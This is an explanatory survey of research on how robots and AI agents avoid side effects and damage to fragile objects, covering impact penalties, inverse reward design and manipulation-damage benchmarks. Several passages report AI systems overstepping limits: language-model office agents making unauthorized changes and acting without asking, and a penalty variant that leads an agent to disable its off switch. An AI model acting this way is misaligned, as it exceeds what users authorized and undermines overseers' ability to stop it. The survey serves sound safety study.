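At €3 each, questions about 40 objects would cost €120, and the fortieth would probably annoy the owner much more than the first. The robot in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) accounts for this with a penalty for interrupting, which is high just after a question and then falls steadily to a minimum. It asks only when its uncertainty about the person's goal outweighs that penalty.

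Suppose the first question in an hour costs €3 and each further question costs €1 more than the last. If the robot comes across several vases like the invented one, it should ask about the first three and take the detour around the fourth, because the fourth question would cost €6 and an answer is worth only €5.39. It could also reduce interruptions by asking about the whole shelf at once.

An answer is worth more if the robot remembers it. If the robot will pass the same vase ten times, knowing what it is saves €5.39 each time, so asking once is worth almost €54. A robot that has just moved into a house should therefore ask more questions than its first few tasks seem to justify, starting with the objects that will most often be in its way.

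People also differ in how willing they are to help. *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (2025) describes a robot that estimates a person's willingness from their replies and relies on them less when they seem unwilling. After one person refused two requests in a row, the estimated chance of getting help fell to 5 percent. The robot then explained that it couldn't use scissors, the person agreed to the next two requests, and the estimate rose to 80 percent.

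Too many questions can also make the answers worse. An owner tired of them may say "yes, move it" without looking up. If that happened with more than about a quarter of heirlooms, asking about the hypothetical vase would be worse on average than always taking the detour.

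## Limiting side effects when values are unknown

A robot can only ask about objects that it or its designer has thought of. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water is in the way, the robot will probably knock it over, because its reward doesn't depend on the vase. The designer can subtract reward for breaking the vase, but the robot could also short out an electrical socket or damage a wall, and nobody can list in advance everything the robot might damage.

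One proposal is to make the robot disturb as little as possible while it does its job. Its designer subtracts an impact penalty from the reward whenever the robot changes the world or closes off options, even if nobody has said the change is bad. Amodei and colleagues argue that side effects tend to be harmful because people have already arranged their surroundings to suit them. Shah and colleagues rely on the same idea when they infer preferences from the state of a room. One penalty might also work for many robots, because side effects are similar across jobs. For example, a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture.

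"Change" is hard to define, though. If the penalty is the difference between the room now and the room at the start, the robot has a reason to stop people from changing anything. The penalty also depends on how the software describes the room, since a spinning fan can count as constant or as constantly changing. Penalizing the robot's influence over its surroundings can be worse. Amodei and colleagues point out that the robot might destroy a vase to remove the option of breaking it later.

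### Counting lost options

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2019), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure change by what the robot can no longer bring about. Let R(x; s) be how easily the robot can get from state x to state s, from 0 (impossible) to 1. The penalty compares the current state with a baseline state, such as the room as it would be if the robot had done nothing:

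d = average over all states s of max(R(baseline; s) − R(now; s), 0)

total reward = task reward − β × d

β sets how much the penalty counts. In the simplest version, R is 1 if the robot can reach s at all, however long it takes, so only irreversible changes cost anything. A discounted version also charges a little for changes that take time to undo.

Suppose a hallway has four places where the robot can stand and a vase that is either whole or broken, which makes eight states. While the vase is whole, the robot can reach all eight, because it could always break the vase later. Once the vase is broken, the robot can reach only the four states with a broken vase. The penalty is therefore

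d = (4 × 1 + 4 × 0)/8 = 0.5

If the robot loses 0.2 points in time by walking around the vase and β is 1, it takes the detour, because the penalty for breaking the vase (d = 0.5) is 0.5 points. Breaking an egg also gives d = 0.5, but the robot will still make an omelette if that earns 10 points. Any β between 0.4 and 20 gives both results.

Krakovna and colleagues chose relative reachability because a simpler measure, based on whether the robot can still return to the baseline, gives the maximum penalty for any irreversible act. Under that simpler measure, a robot that has broken one of a hundred vases gets no further penalty for breaking the rest. Relative reachability only partly solves this problem. Each breakage halves the number of states the robot can still reach, so the first adds a penalty of 0.5, the second 0.25 and the third 0.125. A robot with β = 1 that has cracked two eggs would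 knock over the vase, because the 0.125 penalty is less than the 0.2 it saves by doing so. Raising β to 2 would protect the vase after two eggs but not after three.

### Compared with what?

The choice of baseline matters at least as much as the formula. Krakovna and colleagues tried three baselines in gridworlds, small simulated rooms divided into squares.

| Baseline | The room as it | Problem |
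|---|---|---|
| Starting state | was when the robot began | The robot interferes with harmless events |
| Inaction | would be if the robot had never acted | The robot undoes its own useful work |
| Stepwise inaction | would be if the robot had skipped its last action | Delayed damage goes unpunished unless the robot also predicts the future |

One gridworld is a sushi restaurant in which a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. The robot's task is to reach a certain square and doesn't involve the sushi. With the starting-state baseline, relative reachability led the robot to take the dish off the belt, because the customer eating it would be irreversible. With either of the other baselines, the robot left the dish alone.

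In another test, a vase is about to fall off the end of a belt, and the robot earns a reward for rescuing it. With the inaction baseline, most versions of the penalty led the robot to lift the vase off, collect the reward, and put the vase back on the belt to break. The vase would have broken if the robot had never acted, so an intact vase counted as a lasting disturbance. The stepwise baseline avoided this behavior.

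In these two rooms, which test whether a penalty causes new problems, a robot with no penalty already scored 0.8 and 0.98 on a scale where 1 is the best possible behavior. In a third room, which tests whether a penalty prevents side effects, the robot has to move a box and can save time by pushing it into a corner, where the box gets stuck. The robot without a penalty did this every time, while relative reachability prevented it with all three baselines. However, for each penalty, Krakovna and colleagues chose the β that gave the best result on a score hidden from the robot, which already included the side effects. Somebody deploying a robot in an unfamiliar home couldn't choose β this way because they wouldn't have that score.

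"Doing nothing" is also hard to define for a robot that is already moving. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, which crashes if the driver does nothing. Compared with a crash, spilling coffee in the car brings no penalty. A robot holding a vase has the same problem if doing nothing means letting its fingers go slack. The vase breaks in the baseline, so the robot is not penalized for breaking it some other way.

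### Preserving the ability to do other things

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace reachable states with a set of extra goals. For each extra goal i, the robot learns Qᵢ(a), the most reward it could still earn for that goal after taking action a. The method, called attainable utility preservation, then uses

penalty(a) = sum over i of |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(nothing)|

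total reward = task reward − λ × penalty(a) / (sum over i of Qᵢ(nothing))

Suppose there are three extra goals, each worth 10 if the robot does nothing, and only one of them needs the vase. Breaking the vase reduces that goal's value to 0, so the penalty is 10/30, or a third. With λ = 0.67, the researchers' usual setting, the robot loses 0.22 points.

Surprisingly, the extra goals can be random. Breaking a vase interferes with every goal that involves vases, which may include the unknown goal that people actually have. Turner and colleagues normally used 30 random goals, but five were enough to prevent side effects in their gridworlds. They take this as evidence that the ability to achieve one goal usually goes along with the ability to achieve others.

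The formula penalizes gains as well as losses because a robot that disables its off switch can achieve nearly any goal more fully, so a penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage it. In five gridworld tests, the full method, with a perfect model of each room, avoided every side effect. A version that counted only losses disabled the switch. A version with the starting-state baseline blocked a pallet that was on its way to a person, and one with the inaction baseline put a vase it had rescued back on the conveyor belt.

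A penalty that is too strong stops the robot from working. In these tests, reaching the goal ended the run and reduced the value of every extra goal to zero, so finishing earned a reward of 1 − λ. When λ was above 1, the robot never finished. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the robot does something useful. That way, designers at least encounter inactive robots before destructive ones.

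Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, give a reason for caring about lost options: somebody may want the robot to do another job in the same room. Their robot earns an extra reward for keeping such jobs possible:

extra reward = β × D × sum over i of F(i) × γ^N(i)

F(i) is the probability that the next job is i, and N(i) is the number of steps it would take. γ is slightly below 1, so jobs that take more steps count for less. D is 1 when the current job ends and 1 − γ before that. If putting flowers in the vase takes ten steps and γ is 0.99, that job contributes 0.904 before weighting. Moving the vase two steps farther away lowers this to 0.886, while breaking it lowers the contribution to zero.

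By itself, this reward would make the robot save the sushi, since a future job might need it. The researchers imagine a second robot that has done nothing so far, and replace N(i) with the larger of the two robots' step counts. The sushi is eaten when the second robot does nothing, so that robot could never do a job that needs it, and the first robot gains nothing by rescuing it. The next table gives the average number of unwanted acts per run. In the last column, the robot must collect two coins and can save time by pushing two boxes against walls, where they get stuck.

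| Extra reward | Taking the sushi | Breaking the vase | Trapping the box | Trapping boxes near coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| For future jobs, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| For future jobs, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, estimated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 |

The network matters because the exact method doesn't scale and ran out of memory with three boxes and three coins. The network still worked at that size, but the robot trapped about one box per run, compared with three when it had no extra reward.

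Krakovna and colleagues recommend the inaction baseline here, which compares the outcome with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing from the start. In 2019 they favored the stepwise baseline. They changed their recommendation because of a case in which a robot opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the robot closes the door behind it. Under the stepwise baseline, the robot incurs the penalty for the vase when it opens the door. The broken vase is then the default outcome, so the robot has no reason to close the door. The inaction baseline gives it a reason, but that baseline also led robots to put the rescued vase back on the belt, and the 2020 gridworlds don't include that test.

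A robot can undo its own effects by closing a door it opened or by putting a vase it rescued back in danger. People want the door closed because the draft was a side effect, but they want the vase left safe because rescuing it was the robot's task. To choose correctly, the robot has to know which of its effects somebody wanted, and impact penalties were supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

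### A larger test

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) extends attainable utility preservation to SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states. The game takes place on a large grid of living and dead cells that evolve by simple rules, and the agent can destroy fragile green patterns just by moving through them. The agent's reward depends on other cells, so it has no direct reason to spare the green ones.

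The method needed only one extra goal here, which came from a network trained to compress pictures of the game into a single number. In the task where new cells kept appearing at random, the agent caused 39 percent as many side effects as an ordinary agent and earned 11 percent more reward. In three calmer tasks, it caused about 28, 63 and 75 percent as many. A simple penalty on differences from the starting state led to fewer side effects in some of the calmer tasks, but also less reward. In the task with randomly appearing cells, the agent with this penalty usually wandered around without earning any reward.

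The researchers tested the agents on the same levels they had trained on, which is easier than working in a new home. When they raised the penalty far enough, the agents stopped moving. They also note that the method changes what the agents learn to do but doesn't prevent serious mistakes during training.

### Distrusting the reward in new situations

Another approach leaves out the penalty and treats the robot's instructions as uncertain. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) takes the reward a designer wrote as evidence about what the designer wanted. That evidence is reliable only in the kinds of environments the designer had in mind.

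Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of features, such as time taken and vases hit, with unknown weights w. Let φ be the average features that the written reward produces in the training environment. By Bayes' rule, the probability of any set of weights is proportional to

P(w) × exp(b × w·φ) / Z(w)

P(w) is the prior, b is how well the robot assumes the designer writes rewards, and Z(w) corrects for weights that would make every possible reward look good. If the training rooms had no vases, the vase feature is always zero there. Its weight then doesn't affect w·φ or Z(w), so the robot keeps its prior about vases.

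Suppose a robot considers reward weights of +10, 0 and −10 for hitting a vase equally likely. The average is zero, so a robot that maximizes expected reward would take the direct path through the vase. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot plan for the worst plausible weights, so it assumes −10 and takes the detour. The worst case depends on what is assigned zero reward, and they got the best results by assigning zero to the typical features of the training environment.

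"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method in a gridworld called Lavaland. The designer wrote the reward with only grass, dirt and target squares in mind, but the test maps also contained lava. A robot that took the written reward literally often drove into the lava, while one that used inverse reward design mostly avoided it. The method worked even when the robot had no lava feature and received only 50 raw sensor readings. It worked less well when a classifier first labeled every square as grass, dirt or target, because the classifier labeled some lava squares as targets.

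Household robots face the same risk when their software gives a plastic vase and an heirloom the same label. But a home is full of objects no designer anticipated, and a robot that avoided them all would be of little use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would also avoid a giant pot of gold, and they suggest using the robot's uncertainty to decide what to ask the designer. They also assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of the features, and their calculations require solving a planning problem many times.

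### Penalties still need an estimate of fragility

Saisubramanian and colleagues classify side effects by seven properties. The last column applies them to the vase on the shelf.

| Property | Range | Damaging the vase |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Mild to safety-critical | Depends on what the vase is worth |
| Reversibility | Reversible or not | Irreversible |
| Avoidability | Avoidable or not | Avoidable if there is a detour |
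| Frequency | Common or rare | Rare |
| Stochasticity | Certain or a matter of chance | A matter of chance |
| Observability | Full, partial or none | Full if it shatters, perhaps none if it cracks |
| Exclusivity | Prevents the task or not | The robot still gets the box |

According to one comparison, eight of ten methods for avoiding side effects are meant for effects that an action is certain to cause. In the gridworlds, walking into a vase always breaks it, but a robot lifting a real vase has to estimate the chance that it will break.

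No reasonable β makes up for a bad estimate of fragility. In the hallway example, breaking the vase gives d = 0.5, and the detour loses the robot 0.2 points. If lifting the vase out of the way has a 5 percent chance of breaking it, the expected d is 0.025, and the robot takes the detour only if β is above 8. If the robot mistakes the vase for acrylic and puts the chance at 0.1 percent, β has to be above 400 for it to take the detour. With β that high, breaking a single egg would lose the robot 200 points, so it would never make the omelette.

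An impact penalty also requires the robot's description of the world to include the damage. If the software records a vase only as standing or fallen, a hairline crack doesn't trigger the penalty. Saisubramanian and colleagues mention a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal feces and smeared them around the house. An impact penalty wouldn't have applied here either if the machine didn't distinguish feces from dirt. They also point out that a robot may detect a scratch it has made on a wall without knowing that scratches are bad. Of these problems, an impact penalty solves only this one, because it penalizes the scratch anyway.

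### Equal penalties for unequal losses

An egg and an heirloom vase can each be whole or broken, so breaking either one gives a penalty d of 0.5. A box of nine matches has ten states, from full to empty. Burning all nine leaves only one of those states reachable, so d is 0.9, nearly twice the penalty for breaking the vase. Giving every future job the same probability has a similar effect, because boiling the egg then counts as much as putting flowers in the vase.

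The undiscounted penalty doesn't count losses the robot could reverse. If a robot sweeps a half-finished jigsaw puzzle into its box but could rebuild it, the penalty is zero because the robot can still reach every arrangement. The discounted version penalizes the time that rebuilding would take, which is closer to how the puzzle's owner would see it.

Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states that people value and learning these weights from human feedback. Suppose the designer adds a goal of keeping each object whole, weighted at €2,000 for the vase and 30 cents for the egg. Multiplying each weight by the chance of damage gives the expected loss. The penalty is then only as accurate as the robot's estimates of value, which impact penalties were meant to make unnecessary.

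A penalty that ignores value can still help when the robot's value estimates are poor. Suppose a robot mistakes an heirloom vase for a €3 discount-store item. The direct route is certain to knock the vase over, and the detour costs €6. If the robot trusts its estimate, it breaks the vase to save €3. With a flat penalty of €50 for breaking anything, it takes the detour. It would also spend €6 to avoid crushing a used paper cup, but the owner can accept that loss.

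The flat penalty protects the vase less well against small risks. At a 5 percent chance of breaking, the expected penalty is only €2.50, so the robot lifts the vase even though the true expected loss is €100. A sensible combination is to use the flat penalty or the estimated value, whichever is higher. The robot then takes more care with objects that evidence suggests are precious, and the flat penalty still applies if it wrongly believes an object is worthless. Objects that are obviously rubbish would need an exception.

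### Beyond gridworlds

Versions of these penalties have reached agents built on language models. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt attainable utility preservation by replacing the extra goals with scores from smaller language models. Each smaller model rates a proposed action and a cautious alternative, and the penalty is the sum of the differences. The software also adjusts the strength of the penalty as it goes:

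new λ = λ + η × (harm − target)

With a target of 10 percent and η = 0.1, each harmful act raises λ by 0.09 and each harmless one lowers it by 0.01. In a text adventure game, an agent without the penalty committed ethical violations on 21.5 percent of steps and averaged 54.0 points. With a 10 percent target, it committed them on 10.9 percent of steps and averaged 49.0 points. With a 15 percent target, it committed them on 12.7 percent of steps and averaged 55.5 points, so moderate caution did not measurably lower the score in this game.

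This method solves the problem of choosing λ, but only by letting harm happen and then reacting to it. Overman and Bayati write that it is less suitable for very rare catastrophes. A household could tune a robot this way on drinking glasses, but not on the family's only heirloom, which can't be replaced if the robot breaks it.

*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) reports a more direct penalty on language-model agents that do one another favors at the expense of an absent team. The penalty reduced the harmful share of favors designed as traps from 43.9 to 24.1 percent. The share of favors the agents granted also fell, from 77.5 to 70.5 percent. The researchers specified the harm to penalize, so the experiment doesn't test whether a general penalty would have caught it.

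Agents that work with email and calendars can also cause side effects. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 201 office tasks to 11 language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and checked every change they made against what the user had authorized. The models made unauthorized changes in 15.2 percent of runs, with rates from 5.5 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9 percent for Qwen 3.5 Plus. When a request was ambiguous, such as one to forward an email when two had the same subject, they acted without asking 38.8 percent of the time, although they were instructed to ask. The test doesn't measure severity, so an unnecessary comment on a support ticket counts the same as canceling a series of meetings.

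No published experiment seems to have used relative reachability, attainable utility preservation or the future-task reward on a physical robot. The nearest equivalent is the damage simulator by Balaji and colleagues, who trained robots with a penalty for lost "health" and found that the resulting behavior was also safer on a real robot. That penalty applies to any task, but it again requires a list from the designer, who must set damage thresholds for materials by hand. A list of materials is still much shorter than a list of everything that could go wrong.

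Other robots learn from their accidents. *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026) describes a robot that swung its base into a cabinet while turning. From then on, the agent controlling it checked the area the base would sweep through for every base movement. Another robot hit a camera with its elbow, and its agent then kept the arm away from the cameras. Such rules come too late for the first object hit, but the base check would also protect a vase on the floor, whatever it is worth.

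## Checking whether robots preserve what they handle

Counting how many objects survive a robot's handling would show whether its precautions work, but the standard tests of robot policies don't do this. Researchers usually run those tests in simulators such as LIBERO and SimplerEnv, where a robot can repeat a task many times without risk. Both simulators treat every object as a rigid body, a solid shape that can move and turn but can't bend, dent or crack. A robot that puts a simulated egg on a towel therefore gets the same score whether it squeezes the egg with 2 N or 40 N of force.

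Real eggs do break, but a broken egg can't be reused in the test. People also usually judge the damage by eye, so they would miss a crack on the inside of an eggshell.

### Calculating the damage afterward

Park and colleagues keep the rigid simulators and calculate after each run whether the robot's grip would have damaged a real object. Their benchmark, ManiPhysicsBench, uses a library of 91 objects: 50 from households, 33 from industry and 8 from laboratories. Each entry contains a 3D shape, a mass and material data with its source. The researchers mark whether each value comes directly from a publication, from fitting the model to a published test, or from a similar material. The model of plum flesh, for example, comes from research on loquats. They left out objects such as towels, which ordinary gripping can't damage.

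The check works like this:

- The robot attempts the task in the simulator. For every grip lasting at least 0.2 seconds, software records where the two fingers touch the object, the direction in which they squeeze, and the largest force they sustain.
- A physics solver calculates the damage threshold for that grasp, assuming a soft silicone pad on each finger.
- The software compares the recorded force with the resulting threshold. A single damaging grip means that the robot failed to preserve the object in that run.

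The comparison needs a correction, because a rigid object doesn't give. As a real strawberry and the pads compress, the fingers get closer to the positions they were aiming for, so they push less hard. The threshold for the recorded force is therefore

threshold = R + κq

R is the force per finger at which the solver predicts damage, q is the total compression of the object and pads at that force, and κ is 0.5 N per millimeter. If damage starts at 3 N after 2 mm of compression, the threshold is 4 N. A recorded force of 3.5 N would then be harmless, because it would fall to 2.5 N once a real object had compressed that far.

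The solver's criterion for damage depends on the object. Any crack counts for an egg. A paper cup counts as damaged when any point in its wall has permanently deformed by more than a small amount, while a strawberry or boiled potato counts as damaged when such deformation affects at least 1 percent of its volume. A typical calculation took about 5 minutes for the potato, 9 minutes for the strawberry and almost 50 minutes for a small paper cup. When the solver failed, the researchers used the median threshold of the five nearest grasps on the same object.

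Each task was added only after a check confirmed that a scripted robot could complete it without damaging the object. This outcome, called safe success, was therefore possible for every object.

### How many objects survived

Park and colleagues tested ten publicly available VLAs on SimplerEnv, with 12 attempts per model and object. The table combines all ten models.

| Object | Tasks completed | Completed with the object undamaged |
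|---|---|---|
| Egg | 45.0% | 0.8% |
| Boiled potato | 60.0% | 0.8% |
| Plastic portion cup | 23.3% | 1.7% |
| Small paper cup | 33.3% | 3.3% |
| Strawberry | 55.0% | 9.2% |
| Cherry tomato | 73.3% | 65.0% |
| Average of these six | 48.3% | 13.5% |
| Small plastic drink bottle | 70.0% | 68.3% |
| Walnut | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| Plum | 72.5% | 72.5% |

The average leaves out the three sturdiest objects, which the robots rarely or never damaged. It still depends heavily on which objects are included, because most of the safe successes involved the cherry tomato. With the tomato also excluded, the models completed 43.3 percent of the tasks and had safe successes in 3.2 percent.

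Nine of the ten models never completed the egg task without damaging the egg. Two of those nine never completed it at all, so their results are little evidence of how gently they grip. The other seven completed it a total of 45 times and damaged the egg every time. The tenth model, π0, completed the task nine times and preserved the egg once.

Twelve attempts per model are too few to rank the models. A model with no safe successes in 12 attempts could still have a true safe-success rate as high as 22 percent, at 95 percent confidence, so π0's single success isn't good evidence that it is gentler than the others. But the ten models together had only one safe success in 120 attempts, so their average rate is very probably below 4 percent.

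Most of the eggs counted as "damaged" would probably have had only a hairline crack. The typical force on them was about twice the threshold, or roughly 10 N per finger, which is well below the loads that broke half-eggshells in laboratory tests. The small paper cups fared worse, with typical forces of six times the threshold.

The thresholds could be wrong, so Park and colleagues recalculated the results with the recorded forces halved or doubled, which has nearly the same effect as doubling or halving every threshold. The average rate of safe success rose to at most 24.9 percent when the forces were halved and fell to 3.6 percent when they were doubled. Even the higher figure is about half the rate of task completion. About two-thirds of the increase came from the strawberry, because the robots' grip on it was close to the threshold.

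On LIBERO, 12 models completed 12.3 percent of the tasks with the same six kinds of object, and 1.9 percent safely. Five of the models completed none of the tasks. Results were generally worse than on SimplerEnv, except with the portion cup, which the models preserved in 57 percent of completed tasks, compared with 7 percent on SimplerEnv. The cup's threshold varies so much with the grasp that a robot can preserve it by gripping it in a good place, even by luck.

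### Fully open or fully closed

The robots damaged so many objects because they closed their grippers almost completely on nearly everything. Park and colleagues found that most gripper commands were near fully open or fully closed. The pattern was much the same for an egg, a cherry tomato and a walnut, although the walnut's median damage threshold is more than twelve times the egg's.

In LIBERO, the robot's fingers meet in the middle when the gripper closes fully. With a 45 mm egg between them, each finger's target position is about 22 mm inside the shell. At 1 N per millimeter, that would produce 22 N, but the simulator limits each finger to 20 N. The shell starts to crack at about 5 N per finger, so closing fully applies about four times the threshold force. The researchers measured a median of 3.8 times the threshold for the egg.

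For every grasp they analyzed this way, the researchers found a range of gentler gripper positions that would have held the object without damaging it. The models almost never used that range, probably because of how they were trained. Developers often simplify the gripper data in human demonstrations to two labels, open and closed. A model trained on those labels can learn when to close the gripper, but it gets no examples of closing it partway to hold an egg.

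### Training with gentler labels

Park and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the labels. They had the language model GPT-5.6-Luna read the instructions for about 38,700 demonstrations from the robot dataset Bridge and pick out objects that a full-strength grip could damage. In 8,836 demonstrations, about a sixth of the dataset, they replaced the "closed" labels with a position suited to the object.

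When they had estimates of both the minimum lifting force and the damage threshold, they set the target force at the midpoint. For an egg, the two estimates are about 0.43 and 5.05 N per finger, so the target force is 2.74 N and each finger's target position is 2.7 mm inside the shell. A shared cap on force could lower the target force.

They retrained QwenGR00T, the model that had completed the most tasks on SimplerEnv. The next table gives the number of successes in 12 attempts.

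| Object | Completed, original | Completed, retrained | Undamaged, original | Undamaged, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egg | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Boiled potato | 11 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Portion cup | 7 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Small paper cup | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Strawberry | 9 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Cherry tomato | 12 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| Total out of 72 | 51 (70.8%) | 28 (38.9%) | 10 (13.9%) | 18 (25.0%) |

Seven of the eight extra safe successes were with the potato. An improvement that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but the results for the other five objects hardly changed. The retrained model managed to pick up the egg only once, and damaged it.

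The retrained model could still grip firmly when needed. Both versions closed the gripper almost fully to move a slippery ice cube, and they succeeded about equally often, the original in six attempts and the retrained model in seven. With the other objects, the retrained model generally gripped more fragile ones more gently, except for the cups. The instructions in Bridge usually mention only a "cup", so the new labels didn't distinguish a paper cup from a sturdier one.

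It isn't clear how much of the change came from the labels. The original model had also learned from a second dataset, and the researchers trained the new one with a different method. Some of the lost task success could be due to those differences. A fairer test would train two models the same way, one with the old labels and one with the new ones.

Park and colleagues list other limits of the benchmark besides the lack of tests on physical robots. It covers only grips between two fingers, so a robot that drops an egg or knocks it against a shelf gets no penalty for the damage. The calculation also comes too late to affect the run, so the robot cannot see a cup buckle and loosen its grip. The library includes a vase and a wine glass, but neither was tested.

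### Losing health during the task

Balaji and colleagues count damage while the simulation runs, which lets a robot learn from it. At every time step, their simulator, OopsieVerse, updates each object's health, which starts at 100:

new health = old health − mechanical damage − thermal damage − fluid damage

An object with several parts has the health of its worst part, so a cabinet with a ruined hinge counts as ruined. In most of the experiments, a task counts as safely completed only if every object's health stays above 95.

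Suppose a wine glass starts with 100 points, has a limit of 10 N, and loses 0.1 points per step for each newton above that limit. A 15 N squeeze removes half a point per step, so the glass falls to 95 after ten steps and to zero after 200. A real glass would usually either crack as the force rose or survive. A designer can get closer to this by making the glass lose points much faster, but the formula still describes gradual damage better than sudden breakage.

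The simulator comes with 32 household tasks, most of which a robot can complete in either a harmful or a careful way. Balaji and colleagues tested GR00T, a VLA from Nvidia, on eight tasks without further training. These are some of the results:

| Task | Completed | Completed without damage |
|---|---|---|
| Open a microwave door | 92% | 4% |
| Turn on a microwave | 92% | 12% |
| Open a cabinet-style door | 92% | 32% |
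| Turn on a stove | 88% | 8% |
| Pick up a scrubber | 28% | 8% |
| Move an item from counter to microwave | 20% | 20% |

The researchers report 30 runs per task, but every percentage is a multiple of four, which fits 25 runs better. If there were 25, GR00T opened the microwave door in 23 runs and did so safely in one.

This isn't direct evidence about how GR00T would treat a vase. In most of these tasks, the researchers expected damage to the robot itself or to a door, knob or button. Forcing a hinge is still bad, but a robot can do it without misjudging how fragile anything looks.

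The counter-to-microwave task shows why failed runs matter too. GR00T did no damage in the runs it completed, yet the average health over all runs was only 29, so most of the damage must have happened in the runs it failed. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026), a benchmark with 66 basic scenarios, reports a similar pattern, in which weaker models failed "more dangerously rather than more conservatively".

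### Training on the damage count

A damage count can improve the examples a robot learns from. Balaji and colleagues had people steer a simulated robot through five tasks, half the time with health bars on the screen. They then trained robots on different selections of these demonstrations. A robot trained on all of them wiped a countertop successfully every time, but safely only 35 percent of the time. Leaving out demonstrations in which any object's health fell below 95 made the robots safer across the tasks, and they still succeeded almost as often.

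Subtracting damage from the reward in reinforcement learning also helped simulated robots complete tasks safely more often. The rate of safe success rose from 13 to 33 percent for putting a cereal box on a shelf of fragile items, from 20 to 100 percent for moving a cup of water, and from almost zero to over 80 percent for placing a plate.

The researchers then tested two policies on a real robot arm. One was trained on demonstrations recorded without health bars, and the other on the demonstrations that remained after filtering. They ran each policy ten times on shelving a cereal box near fragile items and ten times on pouring water near a laptop.

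| Result on the real robot | Unfiltered demonstrations | Filtered demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed | 70% | 75% |
| Completed safely | 5% | 65% |
| Unsafe behavior | 75% | 15% |

Unsafe behavior fell from 15 of 20 attempts to 3, far more than chance would explain. The researchers judged safety by watching for spills, toppled objects and visible breakage, so they could have missed small cracks.

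The trial shows that a robot can learn careful habits in simulation and keep them on real hardware, but it doesn't test whether the robot can recognize a fragile object. The policies received the objects' positions as numbers instead of camera images, and had practiced the same tasks in simulation. A policy could therefore do well by learning to keep water away from one place and boxes away from another. Nothing in the experiment indicates that the robot would take more care if somebody replaced the fragile bottle with an unfamiliar vase.

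### Nudges, tilts and slips

A robot can also endanger an object that it never meant to touch. Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeVLA-Bench*, check for this by adding safety limits to existing LIBERO tasks and to tasks from RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen. Three of the limits are especially relevant to fragile objects:

- The robot mustn't move any other object by more than 5 mm.
- It mustn't tilt the object it is carrying by more than 15°, unless the task requires tilting.
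- The object mustn't slip down by more than 2 cm while the gripper is touching it.

Other limits cover contact forces and strain on the robot's own joints. The fifteen models that completed more than 90 percent of the LIBERO tasks broke at least one limit in 18 to 28 percent of runs. In RoboCasa, nine models broke a limit in 38 to 56 percent of their successful runs.

Models that completed more tasks weren't always safer. GR00T N1.7 completed 24.8 percentage points more of the LIBERO tasks than an older model, OpenVLA-7B, but stayed within the limits in 72.0 percent of runs, compared with 77.4 percent for OpenVLA-7B. Fan and colleagues made another model, π0.5, safer by training it to prefer runs that stayed within the limits, which raised its share of safe runs on one group of tasks from 85.0 to 90.8 percent.

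They also score how badly a robot breaks a limit:

severity = min(1, (measured value − limit)/(severe value − limit))

For moving another object, the limit is 5 mm and the severe value is 10 mm. If the robot nudges the vase 7 mm while reaching past it, the severity is 0.4. Any movement of 10 mm or more scores 1, so moving the vase 10 mm scores the same as pushing it off the shelf, though Fan and colleagues note that equal scores don't mean equal harm.

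The 200 N limit on contact force is based on a standard for robots that work near people. That may be reasonable for an arm bumping into a cabinet, but it is about twenty times the total grip force at which an eggshell begins to crack. The 5 mm limit is more useful for a vase on a shelf, because it applies however fragile the vase is.

High scores on familiar tasks may also not carry over to unfamiliar objects. The model VLA-Adapter completed 97.6 percent of the standard tasks in the LIBERO benchmark, but a version of it completed none of the tasks that Park and colleagues set in LIBERO with their own objects.

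### Calculated limits and chosen limits

| | Source of the limits | Harm covered | Depends on where the fingers press? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Calculated from shape and material | Squeezing | Yes |
| Balaji and colleagues | Set by hand for objects and their parts | Squeezing, impact, heat and liquid | No |
| Fan and colleagues | Standards, hardware limits and rules of thumb | Hard contact, nudging, tilting and slipping | No |

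Calculated limits are better for deciding whether a particular grip would crack an egg, and other people can check the material data for mistakes. But somebody has to find those data and run a solver for each new grasp, which can take most of an hour. A quick formula with limits set by hand is more practical for a robot that learns by making thousands of attempts.

Balaji and colleagues acknowledge that their damage formulas are approximations and suggest that language models could supply the values that people now set by hand. That would save work, but the limits would then depend on the same guesses about materials and forces that cause problems elsewhere. A robot could then score well by being careful only where the language model expected damage.

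The calculated limits also depend on human choices, such as counting a hairline crack in an egg as damage. The solver calculates when the object reaches the chosen limit, but not whether the damage would matter to its owner.

None of the three benchmarks weights damage by the object's value. A robot that breaks a paper cup in one of every ten tasks would have the same rate of safe success as one that breaks an heirloom that often. To estimate expected loss, a tester would have to give each object a value and add up the values of the objects the robot damaged.

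### Knowing that something is fragile, and acting on it

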